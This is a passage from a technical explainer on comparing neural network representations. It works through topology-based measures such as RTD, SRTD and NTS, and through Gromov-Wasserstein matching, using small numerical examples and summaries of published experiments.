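Groups of related inputs need more care. If 1,000 video frames come from 50 videos, frames from the same video tend to have similar overlaps, so they provide less information than 1,000 separate photographs would. For groups of equal size m, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

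$$1+(m-1)\rho ,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the overlaps of two inputs in the same group. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 10.5, and the 1,000 frames are worth about 95 independent ones. Resampling whole videos, with all the recorded overlaps of their frames, takes this into account.

The within-group shuffling described earlier also shows how much of the score comes from the groups. If the true pairing of these frames gives an overlap of 0.60 at k = 10, compared with 0.53 after shuffling within videos and 0.01 by chance, then agreement about which frames belong to the same video accounts for 0.52 of the score, and agreement within videos adds only 0.07. The method needs groups of a reasonable size, because an input alone in its group cannot move and a group of two has only two possible arrangements.

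## How does representation topology divergence work?

RTD uses persistent homology to compare two representations at every distance threshold. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a single scale, as they do when setting k for neighbour overlap.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology links every two inputs that are at most a distance t apart in a single representation. It tracks what changes as the threshold t rises from zero, where every input is its own cluster.

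In representation X of the four-point example, A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7:

- At t = 1, A and B link and form a cluster.
- At t = 2, B and C link, so C joins the cluster.
- At t = 3, A and C link, but they are already in the same cluster, so nothing merges.
- At t = 4, C and D link, and all four inputs are in one cluster. The last two links, at 6 and 7, merge nothing.

Persistent homology also records loops. Suppose four inputs lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At t = 1, links appear along the four sides and form a ring around an empty middle. Whenever three inputs are all linked to one another, the method fills in the triangle between them. At t = √2 (about 1.41), the diagonals appear, filled triangles cover the middle, and the loop that formed at t = 1 disappears. Hollows in higher dimensions, such as the inside of a sphere, are recorded in the same way.

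The result is a list of ranges, each running from the threshold at which a feature appears to the threshold at which it disappears. Researchers draw each range as a horizontal bar and call the list a barcode.

### Cluster merges and the minimum spanning tree

Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so n inputs need n − 1 merges. The links that cause these merges form the minimum spanning tree (MST), the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. In X, the tree consists of A–B, B–C and C–D, with a total length of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

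To see why the total is as small as possible, suppose there are c clusters at threshold t. Any set of links that connects all the inputs needs at least c − 1 links longer than t, because shorter links cannot connect those clusters. The merging links include exactly c − 1 links longer than t, so they have the fewest long links at every threshold, and no other connecting set can have a smaller total.

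The same argument gives a formula for the length of the tree. If c(t) is the number of clusters at threshold t, then

$$\mathrm{MST} = \int_0^\infty \big(c(t)-1\big)\,dt .$$

In X, c(t) − 1 is 3 until t = 1, then 2 until t = 2, then 1 until t = 4, so its integral is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, as before.

Merges depend only on the shortest link between two clusters. A chain of closely spaced inputs therefore forms one cluster even if its ends are far apart, and a single stray input between two large clusters can join them early.

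### Combining two representations

Comparing the barcodes of X and Y would miss a difference between them, because a barcode does not record which inputs merge. In Y, where the inputs lie at 0, 2, 3 and 7, merges happen at thresholds 1, 2 and 4, as in X, so the two barcodes are identical. The two trees even contain the same three links, but B joins A first in X and C first in Y.

Serguei Barannikov, Ilya Trofimov and colleagues introduced RTD in 2021. It keeps this information by using a combined graph, which links two inputs at each threshold if either representation's graph links them. This is equivalent to using the smaller of each pair's two distances, which is 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 4 for C–D.

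The combined graph contains every link in X and sometimes more, so its clusters are either the same as those in X or larger. If two clusters merge in the combined graph before they merge in X, RTD counts the range of thresholds in between:

| Threshold t | Clusters in X | Clusters in the combined graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t < 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 1 ≤ t < 2 | AB, C, D | ABC, D |
| 2 ≤ t < 4 | ABC, D | ABC, D |
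| t ≥ 4 | ABCD | ABCD |

The only difference is between 1 and 2, where B and C share a cluster in the combined graph but not in X. RTD from X to Y is therefore 1. In the other direction, Y has the clusters A, BC and D between 1 and 2, which again gives 1, so the average is also 1.

RTD also counts loops that exist in the combined graph but not in the representation. There are none here, because filled triangles cover every ring of links as soon as it forms. Klabunde and colleagues omit loops and describe RTD only in terms of connected clusters.

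The formal definition gives the same value of 1. It uses a larger graph with two copies of every input and one extra point. The first copies have the distances from X, and the second copies have the combined distances. An input's two copies are at distance 0 from each other, and the extra point is at distance 0 from all the first copies. At t = 1, a loop appears that runs from the extra point to B, to B's second copy, along the combined link to C's second copy, to C, and back to the extra point. Nothing fills this loop until B and C link in X at t = 2, so it lasts from 1 to 2. A merge that X lacks therefore becomes a loop in the larger graph, which standard software for persistent homology can find.

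### The full procedure

With the default settings, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of 500 paired inputs.
2. Compute the Euclidean distances within each representation, and divide each table by its own 90th percentile.
3. Take the smaller of the two distances for every pair of inputs.
4. Find the threshold ranges over which a cluster merge or a loop is present in the combined graph but not in X, and add up their lengths.
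5. Repeat for ten subsets and average the totals.
6. Exchange X and Y, repeat the calculation, and average the two results.

If b stands for the total from step 4, and X<sub>s</sub> and Y<sub>s</sub> are the rows of the two representations in subset s, then

$$\mathrm{RTD}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10} b(X_s,Y_s), \qquad \text{final score}=\frac{\mathrm{RTD}(X,Y)+\mathrm{RTD}(Y,X)}{2}.$$

Step 2 can create differences as well as remove them. With linear interpolation, the 90th percentile of the distances in the four-point example is 6.5 for X and 6 for Y. The distance between C and D is 4 in both, but after division it becomes 0.62 in X and 0.67 in Y, so it now contributes to RTD too. RTD is also no longer the same in both directions. It is 0.14 from X to Y and 0.23 from Y to X, for an average of 0.19.

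### What an RTD of zero means

Two representations can have an RTD of zero even if most of their distances differ. Suppose a third representation, Z, places A, B, C and D at 2, 3, 0 and 7. Without normalisation, the distances in X and Z are:

| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Z |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 3 | 2 |
| B–C | 2 | 3 |
| A–D | 7 | 5 |
| B–D | 6 | 4 |
| C–D | 4 | 7 |

Only the distance between A and B is the same in both representations, but in each one, A and B merge at a threshold of 1, C joins them at 2, and D joins at 4. The clusters are therefore the same at every threshold, no loops form, and RTD is 0 in both directions.

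At k = 1, the neighbour overlap between X and Z is 1/2, because C's nearest neighbour changes from B to A and D's changes from C to B. The overlap between X and Y is 3/4, although their RTD is 1. The two measures therefore rank Y and Z differently by similarity to X. RTD depends on when C joins the cluster of A and B, but not on whether C is closer to A or B.

### The original experiments

Barannikov and colleagues first tested RTD on artificial data. They drew 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, split them into between 2 and 12 clusters around a circle of radius 10, and compared each arrangement with the original cloud. RTD rose with every increase in the number of clusters, giving a Kendall's tau of 1. Tau was 0.23 for CKA and 0.14 for SVCCA, an earlier measure that ignores invertible linear changes. It was 0.43 for IMD, which compares the shapes of two sets of points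 without using the pairing between them.

Another test used 500 points arranged in one to five concentric rings and compared each arrangement with the five-ring one. RTD and IMD both had a tau of 0.8, while CKA and SVCCA had −0.2. Five arrangements make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.8 means that nine pairs were in the right order. These are easy cases for a topological measure, because the points have only two coordinates and the arrangements differ in exactly what the measure tracks.

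The experiments on trained networks are harder to interpret. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes several:

- **Training.** The researchers trained two convolutional image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared the activations of the convolutional layers during training with those of the finished network, and RTD fell as training went on.
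- **Shifted data.** They compared representations of ordinary images with those of altered images at different layers. RTD differed between layers and could detect the altered images.
- **Ensembles.** Combining the predictions of several networks works better if the networks make different errors. RTD was a good indicator of how diverse the networks were.
- **Disagreement.** RTD between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions differed.

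The training result is a weak test, since almost any reasonable measure should show a network becoming more like its final state. The correlation with disagreement would be more useful, because it would connect the arrangement of inputs inside a network to what the network does. The survey says this relationship needs more experiments.

### Cost and sample size

RTD is slow to compute because it tracks filled triangles as well as links. With 500 inputs, the larger graph has 1,001 points and up to 167 million triangles. The worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of links and triangles, although typical cases are much faster. When Wang and Hu compared all the layers of ten small image networks, the calculation would have taken several days even with 1,000 images, so they used 500.

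The score also has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, n. The minimum spanning tree gives a rough estimate of this dependence. Its links are typically about as long as the distances between nearest neighbours, which shrink in proportion to n<sup>−1/D</sup> in data of intrinsic dimension D. The tree has n − 1 links, so its total length grows roughly as n<sup>1−1/D</sup>. If the disagreement between two representations stays the same fraction of the link lengths, then for D = 15, going from 500 to 5,000 inputs multiplies the cluster part of RTD by about 8.6 for the same two networks.

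Always using subsets of 500 inputs makes scores more comparable, but it limits how fine a scale RTD can measure. Drawing ten subsets from a million inputs does not remove this limit, because most close neighbours in the full set will never appear in the same subset. RTD covers all distance scales only among the inputs used in one calculation.

### RTD-lite

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, avoid most of the cost by counting cluster merges and leaving out loops. At any threshold, the number of merges that the combined graph has and X lacks is the number of clusters in X minus the number in the combined graph. Integrating this difference over all thresholds turns each cluster count into the length of a minimum spanning tree:

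$$\mathrm{RTD\text{-}lite}(X,Y)=\mathrm{MST}(D^X)-\mathrm{MST}\big(\min(D^X,D^Y)\big),$$

where D<sup>X</sup> and D<sup>Y</sup> are the two distance tables, normally after division by their 90th percentiles. The minimum applies to each pair of inputs separately. In the four-point example without normalisation, the trees have lengths 7 and 6, so the result is 1.

The two directions of RTD-lite can differ by MST(D<sup>X</sup>) − MST(D<sup>Y</sup>), because both subtract the length of the same combined tree in this formula. This difference depends on the total tree length of each representation, not on how the inputs are paired.

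Once the distances are known, building the trees takes on the order of n² operations. On all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes, while RTD ran out of memory. CKA took 36 minutes, but that comparison is less informative because linear CKA can also use d-by-d tables of inner products between neurons instead of n-by-n tables, which is much faster when n is large.

Tulchinskii and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random starts and tested whether each layer was most similar to the same layer in another copy. RTD and RTD-lite, which leaves out the loops, both matched layers correctly 98% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA. RTD-lite was about six times faster than RTD.

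#### A reversed trend on the cluster test

On the artificial clusters, however, RTD-lite had a tau of −1, because it fell with every increase in the number of clusters when it should have risen. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that many clusters around a circle start to resemble a single cluster. They do not expect RTD-lite to be more sensitive than RTD, since its main advantage is speed.

The MST formula suggests another cause. A tree on 300 points has 299 links, and even with twelve clusters only 11 of them run between clusters, so most of the score comes from distances within clusters. For the split data, the 90th percentile is roughly the width of the circle, and dividing by it makes these distances very short. The combined tree uses the short distances, so it is far shorter than the tree of the original cloud. With more clusters, each has fewer points. If the points are assigned to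 clusters at random, neighbours within a cluster then lie farther apart, and the difference in length between the two trees shrinks.

Full RTD equals RTD-lite plus the total length of the ranges for loops. If RTD rises with the number of clusters while RTD-lite falls, and both calculations use the same settings, the rise must come from the loops. The original cluster test is therefore not good evidence that RTD detects clusters through their merges.

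#### Comparing a language model before and after chat training

RTD-lite is fast enough for large numbers of comparisons. Tulchinskii and colleagues used it to compare the base version of LLaMA2-7B with the version fine-tuned for chat, on 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 dialogues. For each text or dialogue, they compared the two models at each of the 32 layers, using the tokens as the points. The 64,000 comparisons took less than a tenth of a second each on average.

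Up to layer 15, the scores for texts and dialogues were similar. The gap then widened, and from layer 24 it exceeded two standard deviations. Tulchinskii and colleagues see this as support for the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes later layers. But the texts averaged 320 tokens and the dialogues 181, and RTD-lite adds up one range per link in the tree, so longer inputs tend to have higher scores for the same change per link. If the change per link grows in later layers, the gap due to length will grow too. Sampling the same number of tokens from every input would remove this problem.

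#### Use in training

Both ends of every range in RTD-lite are distances between inputs, so it is possible to compute how a small change in the vectors affects the score, and to train a network to reduce the score. Tulchinskii and colleagues did this with autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a short vector and then reconstruct it. They added the RTD-lite score between the original and compressed data to the training objective.

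Autoencoders compressed each image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, to 16 numbers. The correlation between the original and compressed distances was 0.879 for an ordinary autoencoder, 0.933 for one trained with RTD-lite and 0.960 for one trained with full RTD. On COIL-20, which shows 20 objects from different angles, the correlations were 0.834, 0.949 and 0.944. These results show that RTD-lite can preserve useful structure when it guides training, which is a different task from comparing two finished networks.

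### Symmetric RTD

Wang and Hu address the asymmetry with a second combined table, which takes the larger of each pair's two distances. A graph built from this table links two inputs only when both representations do. Symmetric RTD (SRTD) compares this graph directly with the one based on the smaller distances, so no averaging over directions is necessary. Its faster version is again a difference between trees:

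$$\mathrm{SRTD\text{-}lite}=\mathrm{MST}\big(\max(D^X,D^Y)\big)-\mathrm{MST}\big(\min(D^X,D^Y)\big).$$

In the four-point example, the larger distances are 2 for A–B, 2 for B–C and 4 for C–D, so the tree has length 8. SRTD-lite is 8 − 6 = 2.

The tree of X lies between these two trees in length, so it splits their difference in length into two parts. RTD-lite is the part from the tree of the smaller distances up to the tree of X, and Max-RTD-lite is the part from there up to the tree of the larger distances. Both are 1 in the example, and they always add up to SRTD-lite. Wang and Hu also prove that, averaged over both directions, Max-RTD-lite is at least as large as RTD-lite. They then place SRTD-lite between the two, but this conflicts with their formula, because the sum of two non-negative numbers cannot be smaller than either of them. Half of SRTD-lite does lie between them.

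For the full measures, which include loops, RTD and Max-RTD add up to slightly more than SRTD, by at most about 3% on the artificial clusters. The two directions of RTD differed by 13.1 with two clusters and by 7.7 with twelve, and those of Max-RTD differed by almost the same amounts with the opposite sign. SRTD keeps nearly all the information in both measures but has the same value in both directions.

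SRTD-lite also showed the right trend on the cluster test. In the table of larger distances, two points are close only if both representations place them close together. Each further split leaves fewer such pairs, so the tree has to use longer links. Wang and Hu conclude that a robust divergence needs both the larger and the smaller distances.

Training with SRTD is faster than with RTD because it requires one calculation instead of two. Training an autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST took 7,209 seconds with RTD and 3,494 with SRTD. The faster versions took 1,498 and 1,183 seconds, and all of them produced compressed data of similar quality. But SRTD still has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs and the normalisation.

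#### Tracing a score back to its inputs

Every range in RTD-lite and SRTD-lite starts with a link between two inputs, so an analyst can see which inputs account for the largest differences. Wang and Hu compared a DeepSeek language model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was derived from, on questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The longest range involved a question about which relatives people may not marry in Canada and a similar one about the UK, both with the answer "Parents or grandparents". Another long range involved two unrelated questions with the answer "I have no comment".

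The total can depend heavily on a few such pairs. On 1,000 items from a different dataset, StereoSet, a single range dominated the score. For DeepSeek and Qwen, however, the three longest ranges add up to about 1.8 of a total of 80, or roughly 2%.

The totals were also a poor guide to which models were related. DeepSeek and its parent had a divergence of 80, compared with 47 for InternLM2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different developers.

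### Normalised topological similarity

To obtain a score with fixed limits, Wang and Hu replace distances with ranks. Their normalised topological similarity (NTS) works as follows:

1. Build the minimum spanning tree of each representation.
2. List every pair of inputs that has a link in at least one of the two trees.
3. For each listed pair, record a value in X and a value in Y.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of values.

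NTS has two versions. NTS-E uses the distance between the two inputs. NTS-M uses the threshold at which the inputs first belong to the same cluster, which equals the longest link on the path between them in the tree. Both range from −1 to 1.

The trees for X and Y both consist of the edges A–B, B–C and C–D. The edge lengths are 1, 2 and 4 in X and 2, 1 and 4 in Y, so the ranks of the first two edges are swapped. Both versions give 0.5.

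X and Z have different trees, which together list five pairs. Each pair has the same merge threshold in both representations, so NTS-M is 1. The order of the pairs' distances differs between the representations, and NTS-E is 0.8. Wang and Hu prove that an NTS-E of 1 guarantees an NTS-M of 1, and argue that the reverse is false. The numerical example in their proof of the second claim doesn't work when checked, but X and Z are a valid example.

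NTS stays the same when the distances change but their order does not, because the links in a minimum spanning tree depend only on that order. Unlike RTD, NTS therefore measures relational agreement. It also uses very few pairs. With 1,000 inputs, each tree has 999 links, so the list contains at most 1,998 of the 499,500 pairs.

#### The chance level of NTS is below zero

Unrelated representations tend to have a negative correlation under NTS, rather than one near zero, because of how NTS chooses its pairs. If the pairing between X and Y is random, the two trees share almost no links. A pair from X's tree is close together in X but at an ordinary distance in Y, and the reverse is true for a pair from Y's tree. Half of the list therefore has low ranks in X and high ranks in Y, and the other half has high ranks in X and low ranks in Y.

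If this separation is complete and the ranks within each half are unrelated, the average product of the two ranks' deviations from their means is −1/16, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. The variance of the ranks is 1/12, so the correlation is −0.75. Real data will not separate perfectly, and NTS-M has many tied values, but the chance level should be well below zero for both versions. An NTS-E of 0 could therefore indicate considerable agreement. Shuffling the rows of one representation and rebuilding the list of pairs would give the chance level for a particular comparison.

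#### Results on image networks

Wang and Hu trained ten copies of an eight-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and compared their layers on 5,000 test images. With NTS, CKA and RSA, similarity fell steadily as the difference in depth between layers grew. SRTD-lite gave irregular results, in which layer 1 could appear closer to layer 8 than layer 4 did.

This is consistent with the 98% accuracy that Tulchinskii and colleagues report. Their test requires only that a layer's counterpart rank first, whereas Wang and Hu also looked at the order of the other layers. A measure can reliably identify the counterpart and still poorly reflect how different the remaining layers are.

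NTS and the RTD measures also changed sharply at the network's final pooling layer, while CKA and RSA did not. Wang and Hu interpret this as a sign that topological measures detect the switch from local features to a summary of the whole image. The architecture does change there, but there is no independent measurement of how much the similarity should change as a result.

#### Results on language models

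They then compared 17 language models, using the last token's vector at layer 6 for 1,000 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Most pairs of models outside the Llama family had a CKA above 0.8, which made it hard to tell families apart. NTS scores were more spread out. The DeepSeek model is known to be related to the Qwen2.5 family, and NTS-E between them was high, while CKA was low.

The high CKA scores may partly reflect CKA's high chance level for wide vectors, so debiased CKA would have been a fairer comparison.

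Wang and Hu rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before computing NTS. Without this step, NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models. The rescaling stretches some axes more than others, which changes which inputs are close together. They mention it only for NTS, so it is unclear how much of NTS's advantage comes from the rescaling. They also chose layer 6 because it separated the models best, so the clear separation there may not be representative of other layers.

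### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte use a simpler approach that does not involve persistent homology. They keep the usual procedure of RSA but first transform the distances with a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

$$g(D_{ij})=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } D_{ij}\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{D_{ij}-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l<D_{ij}<u\\[6pt] 1 & \text{if } D_{ij}\ge u .\end{cases}$$

All distances up to l count as equally short, and all distances of u or more count as equally long. If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, the result is ordinary RSA. If l and u are almost equal, the result depends only on whether there is a link at that threshold.

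Short distances are compressed because measurement noise can make them unreliable, particularly in brain recordings. The argument for compressing long ones is that once two inputs are easy to tell apart, moving them farther apart makes little difference to what later stages can do with them. Long distances may therefore vary between brains, or between networks trained from different random starts, without a change in function.

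In the four-point example, ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation gives 0.95 for X and Y. With l = 1 and u = 3, the correlation falls to 0.71. The transformation removes the difference in the B–D distance (6 in X and 5 in Y) and gives more weight to the exchange of the A–B and B–C distances.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the method could identify which layer of a neural network had produced simulated data by comparing the data with layers from other copies of the network. They ran a similar test with areas of the visual cortex in different people. Measures that emphasised topology were robust to noise and to differences between individuals, and still distinguished the layers and brain areas well.

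## How does Gromov-Wasserstein comparison work without known pairs?

Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) comparison searches for the correspondence between two sets of points, so it does not need known pairs. It can compare sets for which no pairs exist, such as a collection of photographs and an unrelated collection of captions.

### Couplings and the objective

A coupling is a table of nonnegative weights, Γ, with a row for each point in X and a column for each point in Y. The entry Γ<sub>ik</sub> is how much of point i is matched to point k. With n points in X and m in Y, each row adds up to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so the coupling uses every point in full.

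If n = m, a one-to-one matching is a coupling with one nonzero entry, 1/n, in each row and column. Couplings can also split a point's weight among several points in the other set, and must do so when the sets differ in size. For example, if X has two points and Y has three, each point in X has a weight of 1/2, which might be split into 1/3 for one point in Y and 1/6 for another.

Let D and D′ be the tables of distances within X and within Y. The GW distance is

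$$\min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl} .$$

If the coupling matches i to k and j to l, then i and j should be as far apart in X as k and l are in Y. Each term in the sum is the squared difference between these two distances, weighted by how strongly the coupling matches i to k and j to l. The formula uses only distances within X and within Y, so the two sets can contain vectors of different dimensions. The minimum is zero exactly when some matching preserves every distance. Some papers report the square root of this minimum.

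For a one-to-one matching σ, which sends point i to point σ(i), the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\big)^2 .$$

In the four-point example, A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in X and at 0, 2, 3 and 7 in Y. Under the true pairing, the three distances that involve B each differ by 1. The sum includes each pair of points in both orders, so the cost is 6/16, or 0.375. The calculation for the reversed order, which sends A to D, B to C, C to B and D to A, is:

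| Points in X | Distance | Matched points in Y | Distance | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | D–C | 4 | 9 |
| A–C | 3 | D–B | 5 | 4 |
| A–D | 7 | D–A | 7 | 0 |
| B–C | 2 | C–B | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 6 | C–A | 3 | 9 |
| C–D | 4 | B–A | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 27, so the cost is 54/16, or 3.375. The average cost over all 24 one-to-one matchings is 6.29. The true pairing has the lowest cost, and the next best matchings have a cost of 1.375, so the distances alone are enough to recover it here.

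Splitting a point's weight among several partners can't lower the cost any further. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (Vayer, Tavenard and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the two sets have equally many points of equal weight, some one-to-one matching is as good as any coupling. The paper states this for squared Euclidean distances, but the same argument holds for unsquared ones. The GW distance between X and Y is therefore 0.375.

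### RSA with the pairing left open

GW is closely related to RSA, which correlates two lists of distances under a pairing that the analyst fixes in advance. Expanding the square in the one-to-one objective gives a sum of squared distances for X, another for Y, and a sum of products. The first two are the same for every matching, so minimizing the objective means maximizing the sum of products. The mean and spread of each list don't depend on the matching either, so the matching that minimizes the objective also has the highest Pearson correlation. In the example, the correlation is 0.95 for the true pairing and 0.47 for the reversed order.

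Multiplying all the distances in one set by a constant therefore changes the GW distance but not the best one-to-one matching.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* that choosing the matching that maximises CKA is the same kind of problem as Gromov-Wasserstein matching, with centred inner products in place of distances.

A high RSA correlation doesn't guarantee that GW recovers the pairing, because a different pairing might have a higher correlation. As in the earlier example of animals and vehicles, GW recovers individual pairs only if the finer distances agree too.

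### How the search works

Trying every matching is possible for four points but hopeless for a hundred, which have more than 10<sup>157</sup> one-to-one matchings. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, note that finding the best one is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. Practical algorithms instead improve a single coupling step by step:

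1. Choose a starting coupling, often at random.
2. For every point i in X and every point k in Y, compute how badly i's distances fit k's distances if all the other points keep their current matches:

$$M_{ik}=\sum_{j,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{jl} .$$

3. Find the coupling with the lowest total cost under M. This is an ordinary optimal transport problem, which is linear and has efficient solution methods.
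4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coupling stops changing.

Most implementations add entropic smoothing by subtracting ε·H(Γ) from the objective, where H is the entropy of the coupling and is larger when the weights are more spread out. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then solve step 3 quickly. It converts low costs into large weights, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until they have the required totals.

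A large ε blurs the coupling, giving each point many partial partners. A small ε gives a sharper coupling, but Houry and colleagues warn that the standard algorithm can then oscillate between couplings without converging. Smoothing also biases the value, because the smoothed cost between a set and itself is no longer zero. Subtracting half of each set's smoothed cost with itself removes this bias for many common distances. But if ε is too large, the corrected value can be zero even for sets with different shapes.

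Step 2 takes most of the time. Expanding the square turns the sum in M into multiplications of n-by-n tables, which reduces the work from about n⁴ operations to about n³. For 1,000 points, one such multiplication takes about a billion operations, and doubling the number of points makes it take eight times as long.

### Why one run is not enough

The procedure stops at a coupling that small changes cannot improve, and this may be far from the best one. In the four-point example, an unsmoothed run that starts from the reversed order stays there. Step 2 computes the cost of every new match on the assumption that the other points stay reversed, and on that assumption the reversed order is again the best choice, with a total of 3.375 compared with 4.375 for the next-best matching. The run therefore ends at 3.375, although a matching with a cost of 0.375 exists.

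The usual remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective value. Takahashi and colleagues used 500 runs for each comparison, each from a random starting coupling, with values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. They kept the result with the lowest GW distance, calculated without the entropy term.

Houry and colleagues found 25 different local minima in an ordinary problem, matching two poses of a three-dimensional human figure from 500 random starts. In these, the search had matched some body parts to the wrong ones, for instance by exchanging left and right. The search ended at one of the eight best minima from 82% of the starts. The correct matching had the lowest objective value and was reached from more starts than any other, but this is not guaranteed with other data.

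If the pairs are known, the analyst can also compute the Gromov-Wasserstein objective for the true pairing and compare it with the value the search reached. If the search's value is higher, the search got stuck, and more starts may help. If it is lower, a wrong matching fits the distances better than the true one does, so more starts won't recover the true pairs.

### Symmetric data

Some data have several equally good matchings. Suppose the points lie at 0, 1, 3 and 4 in both sets. Matching them in order and matching them in reverse both preserve every distance between points, so even a perfect search can't distinguish the two. When data are nearly symmetric, such matchings are nearly tied, and a little noise can determine which one scores best.

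Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, work out when the correct matching is unique. They object that Euclidean distance within a representation is arbitrary and may differ between two models. They instead derive the distance between two representation vectors from the underlying data, which they assume lie on a curved surface. Under their assumptions, any two models of the same data-generating process share this distance.

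The correct matching is then identifiable, as the only optimum of GW, if and only if the distribution of the data breaks every symmetry of the surface. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle, rotating them by any angle preserves both their distances and their distribution. If the points are denser in some places than in others, most or all of these rotations change the distribution, which rules them out as matchings.

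In some cases, GW has the same optimum as a linear program, which has no local minima to get stuck in. Syrota and colleagues prove this for data in which almost every point has a distinct distribution of distances to the others. In the four-point example, A's distances to the other inputs are 1, 3 and 7 in X and 2, 3 and 7 in Y, and no other input's distances in Y fit A's distances in X as well. The same is true of B, C and D, so comparing these lists of distances is enough to find the true pairing. But if the points were at 0, 1, 3 and 4, the first and last would both have distances 1, 3 and 4, and the method couldn't tell them apart.

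### Larger sets of points

GW has been limited to fairly small sets because it takes cubic time and needs many runs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a paper on alternatives to ordinary representations, applied nine similarity measures to the same networks. It cut the data to 5,000 samples for GW, but GW was still the only measure that returned no value.

The algorithm of Houry and colleagues reduces the time per update to the order of n² and never stores an n-by-n table. It works for a broad class of distances, including Euclidean distance, for which the best coupling depends on the current one only through a linear map between two sets of features. The algorithm alternates between estimating this map and solving an ordinary optimal transport problem, starting with small subsamples.

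On three-dimensional shapes with 10,000 points, the standard smoothed algorithm took 426 seconds and the fastest new version took 5. The standard algorithm ran out of memory at 25,000 points and above. The new version matched two shapes of 177,000 points in just under six minutes on a laptop.

These benchmarks use surfaces in three dimensions, which Houry and colleagues describe with about 20 numbers per point. Network representations usually vary in more ways than that, so the same speed and accuracy may not carry over. The new algorithm is also still a local search, so it can stop at a poor local optimum, but each run needs less computation, which makes it practical to try more starting points.

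### All distances count

*Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2026) likens GW to neighbour overlap because both compare relations within each set and never compare vectors from one set with vectors from the other. Unlike neighbour overlap, GW is a global measure because it uses every pairwise distance within each set, with no cut-off at the k nearest inputs.

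Long distances can dominate the result. Many implementations put squared distances into D and D′ to simplify the calculation, but Houry and colleagues warn that this favours long-range structure and is sensitive to outliers. In the four-point example with ordinary distances, the three pairs that involve B contribute equally to the cost of the true pairing. With squared distances, A–B changes from 1 to 4, B–C from 4 to 1 and B–D from 36 to 25, so B–D, the longest of the three, accounts for 87% of the cost.

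The objective works with any table of relations between points, so the analyst can make GW more local by changing the table. One way is to link each input to its k nearest neighbours and measure distance along the links. At k = 1, the links in the four-point example form the chain A–B–C–D in both representations. Step counts along the chain are the same in either direction, so the objective is 0 for both the true pairing and the reversed order. The exact distances had made the true pairing clearly better.

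A still more local table contains only a 1 where j is among the k nearest neighbours of i, and a 0 elsewhere. The cost of a one-to-one matching is then

$$\frac{2k}{n}\,(1-\mathrm{mKNN}),$$

where mKNN is the neighbour overlap under that matching. The search now looks for the pairing with the highest neighbour overlap. This version has ties as well. At k = 1, four of the 24 pairings in the example reach the highest overlap of 3/4, and only one of them is the true pairing.

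### The distance and the matching accuracy

A GW search produces a distance and a matching, and studies differ in which one they use. The GW distance has no fixed upper limit, and because it is computed without known pairs, it can't show whether the matches are correct. For example, matching points at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line to the same points in reverse order gives a distance of zero, even though every match is wrong.

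Takahashi and colleagues measure matching accuracy as the share of points whose largest weight in the coupling is on their true partner. This requires known pairs, but only to check the result.

Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, use only the GW distance to divide a network into groups of layers. They interpret a low GW distance between two layers as a sign that the network has nearly preserved the distances between inputs, and a high one as a possible boundary between groups. When they ran the language model BERT on Yelp reviews, the distribution of distances between inputs began to change at the ninth block of layers, and the GW distances also changed there.

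One reason given for choosing GW is that networks can permute their neurons without changing their outputs, but Euclidean distances between the representations of inputs already ignore neuron order. GW also ignores which input is which, even though this is known when comparing layers of the same network. If two groups of inputs swapped positions from one layer to the next, and the distances between those positions stayed the same, the GW distance would be zero.

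Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, 2026) tested whether GW and CKA agree on how similar a network's layers are to one another. They ran 256 text passages through three language models and averaged each passage's token vectors at every layer. They divided each layer's distances between passages by their mean, computed the GW distance for every pair of layers, and correlated these GW distances with the CKA scores. Because GW measures difference and CKA measures similarity, perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of −1.

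| Model | GW and CKA | CKA and separation in depth | GW and separation in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.86 | −0.48 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.68 | −0.89 | 0.54 |
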